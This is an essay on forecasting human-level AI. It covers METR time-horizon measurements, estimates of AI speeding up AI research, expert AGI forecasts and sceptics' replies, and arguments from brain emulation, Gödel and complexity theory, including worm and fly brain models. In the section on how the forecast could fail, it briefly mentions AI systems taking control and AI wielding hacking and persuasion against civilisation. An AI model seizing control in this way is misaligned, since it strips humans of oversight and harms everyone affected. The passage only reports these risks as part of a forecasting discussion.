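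The best-known measure of AI progress in software is the time horizon, devised by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, or 80 percent of the time for a stricter version. The 50 percent horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 and every three or four months from 2024. In January 2026 the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March METR's estimate for the best model was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, already thought the prediction much too conservative. The measurement was becoming unreliable because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

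AI does best where a computer can check the answer. Developers can let a model attempt a proof or a program many times and reward the attempts that pass. They can't easily do the same for choosing a research direction, where success may take years to show. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers METR's tests of models on tasks that are harder to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

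AI appears to be speeding up AI research, which combines checkable work with judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main measurement as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Its staff had eleven weeks at the company and, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up over the next year. But Anthropic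 redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions.

A doubling of overall progress would imply a much larger boost to individual researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in stages. Better models come from more computing power and from better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour (L) and computing power for experiments (C). If the two matter equally, then

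rate of improvement ∝ √(L × C)

With C unchanged, improving methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because the easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times. If better AI keeps making research faster, an extrapolation that Cotra treats as naive leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within about a year. This result depends heavily on METR's uncertain starting figure.

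### Short forecasts and their definitions

Several prominent people now expect human-level AI before 2030, and some think it is already here. They are not all forecasting the same thing.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI | AGI, with no definition given | Already reached by September 2026 |
| Shane Legg of Google DeepMind | "Minimal AGI": an AI agent that can do the cognitive things people typically can | 65% chance before 2028 |
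| Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind | AGI: human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | Within two to three years |
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR): a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than only the best human ones | Probably during 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

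Legg's figure is a provisional estimate that Digg reported in November 2026. Hassabis has also proposed a test that very few humans would pass. Kanchwala calls it the Einstein Test in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Researchers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

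Huang and Brockman made their claims after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares the model with published tests of general intelligence. On ARC-AGI-3, in which a player must work out the goal of an unfamiliar game without instructions, Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard setup and 99.9 percent when the software preserved its reasoning between requests. These scores are strong evidence of general problem-solving, but none of the milestones in the table requires a machine to do the physical work that people do. Most of the forecasters also build AI or sell the chips for it, which gives them an interest in early dates. The AI Futures Project doesn't have that interest, and it publishes how it reaches its forecasts.

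### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

The project, run by some of the people behind *AI 2027*, first extrapolated from METR's time horizons. If models can now handle tasks of length H₀, and that length doubles every d months, they will reach length H after t months:

t = d × log₂(H / H₀)

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts the arrival of an Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time for AI task length from 5.5 to 4 months and cut the required task length from three years of work to one. Partly because of these changes, his median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

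The table uses a rough calculation to show how sensitive the method is. It starts from the 80 percent horizon of 3 hours reached in April 2026 and counts a working year as 2,000 hours. The project's own model has many more parts.

| Growth in task length | One-year tasks | Three-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 5.5 months | August 2030 | Spring 2031 |
| Doubles every 4 months | June 2029 | December 2029 |
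| First doubling takes 4 months, each later one 10% less than the one before | May 2028 | July 2028 |

Tripling the required task length changes the date by at most nine months, while letting the doublings speed up brings it forward by more than a year. In the last row the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, a sign that such a curve shouldn't be extended very far. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that the method has "huge weaknesses". They don't know what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagree strongly about how much the trend will accelerate.

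They therefore came to prefer a measure called uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no gain, so they estimate how quickly (uplift − 1) doubles and extend that trend to the level they think an Automated Coder would provide.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their dates again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* after METR's November estimate, which they read as a 1.7-fold speed-up in progress due to AI. They extended recent trends in several ways and projected that the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also looked at only those runs of their simulation in which AI was already speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. Half of those runs reached the milestone by February 2027, or somewhat later if the runs also had to match a smaller speed-up in May.

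The agreement between these methods is weaker support than it looks, because most of them use information from the same company, including staff members' estimates of their own productivity. The filtered simulation also relies on runs that its forecasters had recently considered very unlikely, since even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up that large by November. If METR's true figure is closer to the 1.4 found across all developers, the filter has kept the wrong runs. The dates also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, although the same post calls for a pause. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and worries that some people are overreacting to one report.

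### The sceptics' case

The best current sceptics accept that AI is improving quickly but doubt that benchmark results carry over to ordinary work, or that AI will accelerate its own development. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google have released on their internal research tasks. The extrapolation gives the best models an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours of human work on 1 September 2026. The central estimates are about 12 minutes from OpenAI's data and 9 minutes from Google's, so the extrapolated horizon is 133 and 177 times as long. Comparing the same models reduces these ratios to 33 and 41. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasters' charts predict.

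Critics have replied that Anthropic may be ahead of the other two companies, and that some tasks in the internal data may be impossible for anyone. Neither point seems likely to explain all of a thirtyfold gap, and Naam's data come from real work. His data give good reason to doubt a date of 2027 but little reason to doubt 2226, because a 177-fold gap is about seven and a half doublings. If each doubling took five years, many times slower than any trend described here, the gap would close in 37 years.

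Naam's other argument, in Naam (2026), *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, by his estimate. For example, if each advance led to another one-fifth as large, the total would be 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 and so on, or 1.25. The feedback would add a useful 25% to the first advance, then fade. Naam published the estimate in September, saying that he saw no signs of runaway acceleration and that he could be wrong. METR's report six weeks later is evidence against him, though he objects, with some justification, that the public can't see the most important part of it.

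In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Even if they are entirely right, machines could still match people long before 2226, because the claim about human-level intelligence concerns what machines can do, whether or not anyone has adopted them. Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, thinks their strongest arguments dispute only the speed and scale of the change.

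Naam's case would be weaker if time horizons inside OpenAI and Google began to grow as fast as benchmark horizons, or if Anthropic released the redacted evidence and it showed AI driving a sustained acceleration. If a model designed tests that METR's staff wanted to use, that would count against the broader claim that AI lacks judgement. The AI Futures Project's current forecast will have failed if 2028 ends with no Superhuman AI Researcher and nobody has deliberately slowed development.

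### How the two-century claim could still be false

Governments could halt the development of more capable AI, and more than half of the researchers in Sandle's report favoured slowing or stopping it. But a halt would make a forecast for 2226 wrong only if it began before machines reached the human level, covered every country able to build them, and lasted. If a ban started in 2030 and had a 1 percent chance of breaking down each year, it would have about a 14 percent chance of surviving to the end of 2226. If the yearly chance of breakdown were 2 percent, its chance of surviving would be about 2 percent. Very few international agreements have lasted two centuries, and this one would become harder to enforce if computing kept getting cheaper.

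A nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or AI itself could destroy the industries that make advanced chips, or kill nearly everyone. A temporary collapse might delay progress by only decades, so a catastrophe would have to be permanent or come late in the two centuries to make the forecast fail. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, thinks AI systems could take control within six to twelve months. If they did so after matching human abilities, the forecast of human-level machine intelligence would have come true, and only the forecast of copied human minds could still fail. Both could fail if systems that excelled at hacking and persuasion but could not yet do physical work brought civilisation down.

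Machines might also stop short of full human ability, for example in physical work, which HLMI includes but the short forecasts leave out. Robots have to practise in the real world or in imperfect simulations, so their developers can't collect millions of graded attempts as easily as they can for a proof. In the IEEE Spectrum feature, Ruchir Puri of IBM said caring and empathy were among the traits that machines might lack for a long time. One missing skill would rule out HLMI, but a few would make no difference under Bostrom's threshold of most human jobs. To keep machines below that threshold, a larger shortfall would have to persist through two centuries of work by engineers who, judging by 2026, will have a great deal of help from AI.

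The claim is most vulnerable to a change in how human-level intelligence is defined. If the definition requires consciousness, as it did in Brooks's version of the question, a machine could do every job and pass the Einstein Test without meeting it.

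## The argument from understanding the brain to building a mind

Surveys and trend lines both depend on how people interpret recent progress in AI. An older argument for human-level machines starts from the brain instead. Human intelligence exists, brains produce it, and brains consist of ordinary matter, so people should be able to make something else that does the same. In its simplest form the argument has three premises:

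1. The brain is a physical system, and its physical workings produce human intelligence.
2. People can find out how the relevant workings operate.
3. People can build what they have found out.

Together these imply that people can build a machine with human intelligence. They do not imply that anyone will, or by when.

### Chalmers's emulation argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, adds a time limit and an escape clause. His emulation argument runs as follows:

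1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If people emulate it, there will be AI.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

"AI" here means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and a "machine" is any complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. The heart and the liver are machines by this definition, and Chalmers sees no reason to treat the brain differently. Some dualists disagree because they think a nonphysical mind affects the brain and behavior. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness but finds little evidence for this strong form of it. He says people might be able to emulate even a nonphysical process, though he does not consider this settled.

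The main difference between the two arguments is that the simple one requires people to find out how the brain works, while Chalmers's requires only that they simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour. He argues that anyone who could simulate physics closely enough at the smallest scale could simulate any machine, and that biologists keep getting better at modelling living systems, with no limit in sight. The point about physics only concerns what is possible in principle, since simulating every particle in a brain might take more computing power than anyone will ever have. The claim that people will be able to simulate a brain before long therefore rests on the expectation that science will keep advancing.

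To get from emulation to AI, Chalmers measures intelligence purely by behaviour. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block have argued that a system could behave just like a person and still lack a mind. Chalmers disagrees with them but sets the dispute aside, because machines that produced superintelligent work would transform the world whether or not they had minds.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using a capacity they have to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers lists disasters, shortages of resources, lack of interest and active prevention. The definition is limited to capacities that people already have, because the claim "there will be AI unless something prevents it" would otherwise be almost empty. Resource shortages are a borderline case, since people who could never get the resources to build something arguably never had the capacity. Chalmers thinks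 the most likely defeaters are motivational, meaning that people choose not to build such systems or stop others from building them. When he raised the possibility of prevention at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the US government would not try to prevent AI, for fear that a foreign power would build it first.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean "within centuries". *The Singularity: A Reply*, his 2012 response to critics, gives a rough timetable. He expects that by the end of this century people will be able to produce very good simulations of individual brain cells, their connections and their capacity to change. He allows another century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall architecture, and a third for the body and its surroundings. That takes the timetable to about 2300, more than seventy years past the deadline of 2226. Yet in 2010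 Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at more than half. The two estimates are compatible because the timetable is deliberately cautious and covers only emulation, and there are other ways to build an intelligent machine.

### Three routes to a human-level machine

People often run together three different projects: engineering the brain's principles, copying a brain, and building intelligence by other means.

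Engineers who want to use the brain's principles have to learn how it solves problems, but they can ignore most of the biology. Bostrom, in The Conversation, calls AI built this way neuromorphic AI. He thinks that a full understanding of the brain is a very long way off, but that programmers might need only a few basic principles.

Copying a mind requires detailed measurements of the brain and good models of its parts, but no theory of how those parts produce a mind. Chalmers thinks brute-force emulation could come first and theory later, because scientists could experiment on an emulation far more easily than on a living brain. Bostrom thinks attempts at copying will probably contribute to neuromorphic AI before they produce even a crude emulation.

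Other ways to build intelligence might include deriving it from mathematics, training a system on data, or running an artificial version of evolution. Chalmers argues separately for the last of these. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, he says, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. In a commentary on his article, Carl Shulman and Bostrom object that intelligent observers will always find themselves on a planet where evolution produced intelligence, even if it almost never does. Human existence is therefore weak evidence that the process is easy. They also note that intelligence seems to have evolved separately in octopuses, which is better evidence. Chalmers accepts enough of their case to make evolution secondary to emulation in his argument.

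| Route | What people need to know | Would it copy a particular person? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering the brain's principles | How the brain solves its main problems | No |
| Copying a brain | How its parts are connected and how each behaves | Yes, if the copy is detailed enough |
| Other means | A method of design, training or search that works | No |

Any of the three would make the claim about human-level machines true, but the claim about copies of human minds made from their brains requires copying.

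### How much AI owes to neuroscience

Developers have produced most of AI's current abilities by means other than understanding the brain. AlphaZero, a Google system that Jeff Speaks discussed in a 2018 lecture at the University of Notre Dame, is a simple early example. Its developers gave it the rules of chess and had it play against itself. By their account, it overtook the leading chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, and it played in ways radically unlike any human. Nobody had to discover how a grandmaster's brain chooses a move. Today's language models learn mainly by predicting text and practising on scored tasks, and they can prove theorems although neuroscientists cannot explain how a mathematician's brain does it.

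Neuroscience did contribute to artificial intelligence, mostly early on and through general ideas. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a simplified mathematical neuron, the ancestor of the units in today's artificial neural networks. Convolutional networks, which transformed image recognition in 2012, repeat small feature detectors across an image, a design that goes back to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's studies of vision in cats. Reinforcement learning, in which a system repeats what earns a reward, has roots in the psychology of animal learning. But backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting a network's connections, did not come from observing brains, and researchers still debate whether brains do anything similar.

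The two fields have also drifted apart. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, quote the AI researcher Pat Langley's complaint that over twenty years AI researchers lost interest in modelling human thought and familiarity with psychology. AI still improved enormously, and the Infinite Faculty blog post *What cognitive science can learn from AI* argues that cognitive science can now learn from AI too, including about the scale and richness of what a system learns from.

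So researchers could give AI many of its abilities without understanding the brain, but they still needed text written by people for language models to learn from. Training on that text gives a model the results of human thought without anyone having to know how people think. This may partly explain why AI is so much better at written work than at physical skills that people never wrote down.

### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

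The premise that people can find out how the brain works is hard to test, because nobody knows the right answer to check a theory against. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by applying standard neuroscience methods to a device that engineers already understand completely.

Jonas and Kording studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Its 3,510 transistors, which are tiny switches, take the place of neurons in the comparison. A separate team had removed the chip's casing, photographed it under a microscope and traced every connection, producing the equivalent of a complete connectome. That team then used the map to build a simulator that tracks every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording used the simulator to start up three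 games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, which they treated as three behaviours of an animal.

They also had a clear standard of success. A successful analysis would recover something like the description that computer science students learn, in which a processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and uses it to move or combine numbers held in small stores called registers.

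| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several distinct "types" | The chip has one physical type of transistor |
| Disabling one transistor at a time | 1,565 made no difference, 1,560 stopped every game and the remaining 385 stopped only some | No transistor is specific to a game; each helps with simple functions such as addition |
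| Relating each transistor's switching to the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors seemed strongly "tuned" to brightness | The five examples shown have no direct connection with pixel brightness |
| Averaging activity across a region | Rhythms resembling those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether activity in one region predicts later activity in another | Several real influences between regions | The method also missed a real influence and reported a false one |
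| Reducing all activity to six components | Some components matched the chip's clock and its read-write signal | The signals are real but reveal little about how the chip computes |

None of the methods produced anything close to the textbook description. The results looked much like published findings about brains, which is worrying because a neuroscientist who saw them in an animal might well report a *Donkey Kong* neuron. Jonas and Kording conclude that even unlimited data would not be enough to understand the brain without better methods of analysis.

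An obvious objection is that brains, unlike processors, are analogue, vastly more parallel, and the product of evolution. Jonas and Kording agree but point out that many of the differences should have made the chip easier to understand. It has one kind of transistor where the brain has hundreds of kinds of neuron, it behaves the same way every time, and experimenters can reach every part of it. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* adds that an engineer could understand the chip by describing each module and how the modules fit together, but nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether it has a comparable hierarchy.

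Other replies question how much the experiment proves about neuroscience. Starting up three games is a narrow range of behaviour, and a neuroscientist would try to design tasks that isolate one function. Jonas and Kording accept that disabling transistors might have revealed more if the chip had been repeating one arithmetical operation. They also used classic methods and suggest that newer ones might do better, so a failure of the methods of 2017 is poor evidence about those of 2100. In *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?*, a forum post for Numenta, a company that works on brain-inspired AI, Subutai welcomes the test but says that the shortcomings of current techniques were already obvious to people in that line of work.

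There may also be permanent obstacles. In *Why computational complexity may set impenetrable barriers for epistemic reductionism*, Herzog, Doerig and Sachse (2023) argue that under certain mathematical conditions nobody could explain the mind in terms of the brain, even if the mind is entirely physical. In *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain behaviour mapping*, Ozkirli (2025) extends the idea to the long search for reliable links between brain measurements and behaviour.

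Even then, copying might succeed, because it requires knowledge of the parts, which is less demanding than understanding the whole. The microprocessor study contains a small example. Its simulator ran the games using an accurate map of the chip and a correct rule for how a transistor responds to its inputs, and nobody had to explain how the whole chip produces *Donkey Kong*. Brains are much harder to copy because scientists do not yet have such a rule for each neuron.

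### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Some critics accept that people can build impressive machines but argue that no computer could match the human mind even in principle. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose base their case on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. The theorem applies to any formal system F (a set of axioms and rules) that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and consistent, meaning that it never leads to a contradiction. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that is true exactly when F cannot prove it. If F proved G, it would prove something false, so a consistent F cannot prove G, and G is true.

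A computer that proves theorems works like a formal system. Lucas argued that for any such computer, a human can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true, while the computer can never prove it. He concluded that the human mind must be more than any such computer. The argument still has supporters, and *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (Against Professional Philosophy, 2025) includes it in a broader case against artificial general intelligence.

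The trouble is that the human has shown only a conditional:

if F is consistent, then G is true.

A suitable F can prove this too. To reach G itself, the human has to know that F is consistent. That may be easy for a simple system, but Lucas needs it for a system as complicated as a person's entire mathematical reasoning. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) note in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* that a core objection is that people cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound. Mathematicians make mistakes, and if a person's reasoning is inconsistent, Gödel's theorem sets no limit on a machine that reproduces it.

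Panigrahy and Sharan prove a narrower result in the same tradition, that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may decline to answer. It is trusted if some people assume that it is accurate, and human-level if it can solve every problem that a human can provably solve. Their proof uses a program Q that takes another program P and a record of the AI examining P. If the record is genuine and ends in the verdict that P always halts, Q runs P on that same input and returns a different output. Otherwise Q stops at once. If the AI is accurate, Q always halts, because it only runs programs that the AI has correctly approved. People who trust the AI can work out that Q always halts. But if the AI approved Q, someone could give Q its own code and the record of that approval, and Q would have to return an output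 different from its own, which is impossible. So the AI can never approve Q, and there is a problem that these people can solve and it can't.

The theorem is sound, but it does not rule out a machine as capable as a person. Its standard for human-level intelligence is extreme, since a machine fails it by not solving a single specially constructed problem, and people are not accurate in the required sense either. Gödel's theorem also hasn't prevented AI from solving problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

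Even if Lucas and Penrose were right about the limits of computers, they would not have ruled out other machines. Penrose believes that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that if nature uses such processes in brains, engineers might use them in an artificial system. So if Penrose is right, uploading a mind to an ordinary computer may not work, but human-level machine intelligence could still be possible.

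### Dreyfus and embodied skill

Hubert Dreyfus made a different objection in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). At the time, AI researchers mostly tried to write down knowledge as facts and rules for handling symbols. Dreyfus argued that skilled people act without consulting rules, as an experienced driver does when braking, and that people understand most situations through having bodies, needs and a lifetime of practice in a shared culture. He also argued that any list of rules would need further rules about when to apply it, with no end.

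Dreyfus's criticism of the AI of his time has held up well. Rule-based programs never acquired common sense, and the systems that eventually did much better are neural networks, which learn their skills from examples rather than from hand-written rules. Chalmers uses this distinction in his reply. Dreyfus denied that the brain follows symbolic rules but allowed that it might be another kind of mechanism, such as a network of simple connected units, which people can build.

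The point about bodies is harder to dismiss, but a body is also something that could be built. Chalmers suggests giving an AI a robotic body among other intelligent systems, or simulating a body and its surroundings along with the brain. Speaks, in his Notre Dame lecture, accepts that an emulated brain in a computer could not make a cup of coffee, but sees no barrier in principle to a robot body that could. Building or simulating a body adds work, which is why Chalmers allows an extra century. Bodies matter most for thresholds such as HLMI that include physical tasks.

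### The claim that learning a mind is intractable

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that human thought may be a form of computation, so they don't dispute that a machine could think in principle. But they argue that nobody could find the right program in practice. A problem is intractable if the resources needed to solve it grow explosively as it gets larger. For example, if each extra bit of input doubled the work, a 300-bit input would take more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe.

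Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw unlimited, error-free examples from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s with something a human might do in it. From these, Ingenia must find a program A, no longer than a fixed limit, that has a reasonable chance of satisfying

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s is the set of human-like ones in situation s, so |B_s|/|B| is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random. The term ε(n) is a small margin that may shrink as n, the size of the situations, grows, but not too fast. Ingenia can use any method, present or future, and only has to do slightly better than chance.

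Van Rooij and colleagues then link this task to one that computer scientists already consider intractable. Someone receives sample inputs with yes-or-no labels and a promise that either a short, efficient program predicts every label perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. They must say which is true. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, anyone could apply it to the samples and test the resulting program on new ones. The first case would hold if the program beat chance, and the second if it did not. A fast method for Ingenia's task would therefore also solve the intractable one, so no such method exists. Van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI made in the next few decades can only be a "decoy" that fails to capture human behaviour even approximately.

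Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the definition of D changes partway through this proof. D is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of Ingenia's task, but in the link to the intractable problem it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including the output of a scrambling function designed for secret codes. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on scrambled data. The proof therefore shows that no fast method learns everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

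Guerzhoy also shows that the same reasoning would rule out tasks computers can already do. The mathematics doesn't change if human behaviour is replaced with the labels on a standard collection of photographs, so learning to recognise those photographs should be intractable, but computers have done it since 2012. The proof would even apply to telling dark images from bright ones.

To repair it, someone would have to define the distribution of human behaviour mathematically and show that it is hard to learn. They would also have to account for learning systems' built-in tendencies, which suit some kinds of data. Arguing that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms, some of them unlearnable, would not obviously help, since people have little working memory and usually need pen and paper to do this. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that learning human behaviour is feasible. In a later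 workshop paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) adds that a physical process on Earth has already produced beings with human-level language. If producing them were intractable, either a widely held assumption of computer science would be false or something exponentially unlikely would have happened.

Guerzhoy's objection is decisive against the theorem's main conclusion. Practical experience also counts against it, because Ingenia's target is so low. Almost every string of letters is a nonsensical answer to a question, so a model that answers sensibly even a tenth of the time does far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that the likeness between AI and people breaks down under rigorous testing, but their theorem makes the much stronger claim that even slight success is impossible. Problems that are hard in the worst case are also often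 manageable in practice. The Computational Complexity blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) observes that AI is delivering most of the benefits people once expected only if every problem with easily checked solutions were also easy to solve, while encryption remains secure.

### Capability without a date

The argument from the brain is a strong reason to think that machines can match human capability. Rejecting it requires identifying something in human intelligence that no artificial system could reproduce, and none of these objections does so. The argument holds even if neuroscientists never explain the brain, because it might still be possible to build such a machine by copying a brain or by other means. It gives weaker support to copying a particular person, which depends on measuring one brain in enough detail and having reliable models of its cells.

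The argument cannot supply a date, because none of its evidence concerns the speed of progress. People could tell from watching birds that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but not that the first powered airplane would fly in 1903. Chalmers chose "within centuries" because it was cautious but still interesting, and his premises would be at least as plausible if they said "within a thousand years". A forecast for 2226 needs evidence about rates of progress. For human-level machines, that evidence now comes almost entirely from AI systems that nobody designed by first understanding the brain.

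## Experiments that copy small brains in software

Researchers do not yet have both an accurate wiring map of any animal's neurons and a reliable rule for how each one behaves. But work on worms and flies has come much closer than work on people, so small animals provide the best evidence on whether copying a brain can succeed.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web summary of a report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), sets minimum requirements for calling a model an emulation. The model must cover nearly every neuron, follow an accurate map of the synapses, include different types of cell and run on the timescale at which neurons fire. A model that meets these requirements can still be a poor copy, because fidelity also depends on how closely its activity matches the real brain's.

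| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Largest recordings of single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | About 300 | Complete, from about ten animals | About half the nervous system |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete, for both sexes | Tens of thousands of neurons |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, checking unfinished | About 80 percent of the brain |
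| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex | About a million neurons |

### The worm

The first connectome of *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, appeared in 1986. Its makers spent 15 years on the project, tracing neurons through printed microscope images with coloured pens. They combined material from five animals and found about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. Forty years later, no one has convincingly emulated the worm, although an ordinary computer can run a network of that size.

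The main reason is that the map does not show how the neurons behave. Most worm neurons seem to send smoothly varying signals instead of the all-or-nothing pulses, or spikes, that are common in other animals. To measure those signals precisely, scientists have to cut the worm open and hold it still, and they can record only one or a few cells at a time. The worm also makes more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can travel between cells without passing through a synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers activated neurons in the worm's head with light and watched how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took different routes from those expected from the wiring, because some travelled outside the synapses.

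OpenWorm, an open project launched in 2011, joined the connectome to a simulated body. Its worm can crawl, but in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals ran only from the neurons to the body, so the worm could not react to its surroundings. The project also lacked measurements for most of the worm's ion channels, the pores that control a cell's electrical behaviour, so it used values from other species.

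BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, added the missing feedback. It has 136 detailed neurons, 14 kinds of ion channel and 96 muscles, and it zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real worm does. But its developers checked only five of the neurons against electrical recordings, then adjusted the synapses until the network's overall activity resembled that of real worms. This adjustment makes it hard to tell whether the same mechanisms produce the movement in the model and in the worm. The model also falls short of the minimum for an emulation, because it has fewer than half of the worm's neurons and reproduces only one main behaviour.

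Better data could settle whether a worm's brain can be emulated. Another team trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict their brain activity roughly 14 seconds ahead. Zanichelli and colleagues extrapolated from how the errors shrank with more data, and estimate that predicting two minutes ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. A 2023 proposal to measure how every neuron responds to its inputs would need thousands of hours of experiments. Work on *C. elegans* is therefore good evidence that a wiring map is not enough, but weak evidence that emulation is impossible, because nobody has yet collected the other data. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026), a paper on running a worm model on a brain-inspired chip, also lists incomplete biological data among the main barriers to large neural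 simulations.

### A model of the fly brain

In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium completed a connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain*, an earlier attempt to model the whole fly brain, covered only 20,089 neurons and had to predict their connections from images of individual cells.

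Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the FlyWire map into a working model of 127,400 neurons, 91 percent of the number in the completed map. Zanichelli and colleagues require 90 percent for a "whole brain" in their report and 95 percent in the web summary, so the model meets the first threshold but narrowly misses the second.

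Every neuron in the model follows the same rule, called leaky integrate-and-fire. The neuron adds up its inputs while its voltage leaks back towards a resting level. If the voltage reaches a threshold first, the neuron fires and resets. Two equations describe this:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V_rest is its resting level of −52 millivolts (mV), and g is the input still acting on it. T, which is 20 milliseconds (ms), sets how fast the voltage changes, and τ, which is 5 ms, sets how fast the input fades. When another neuron fires, g changes by 0.275 mV for every synapse between the two cells, after a delay of 1.8 ms. The change is positive if the sender excites its targets and negative if it inhibits them. The neuron fires when v reaches −45 mV.

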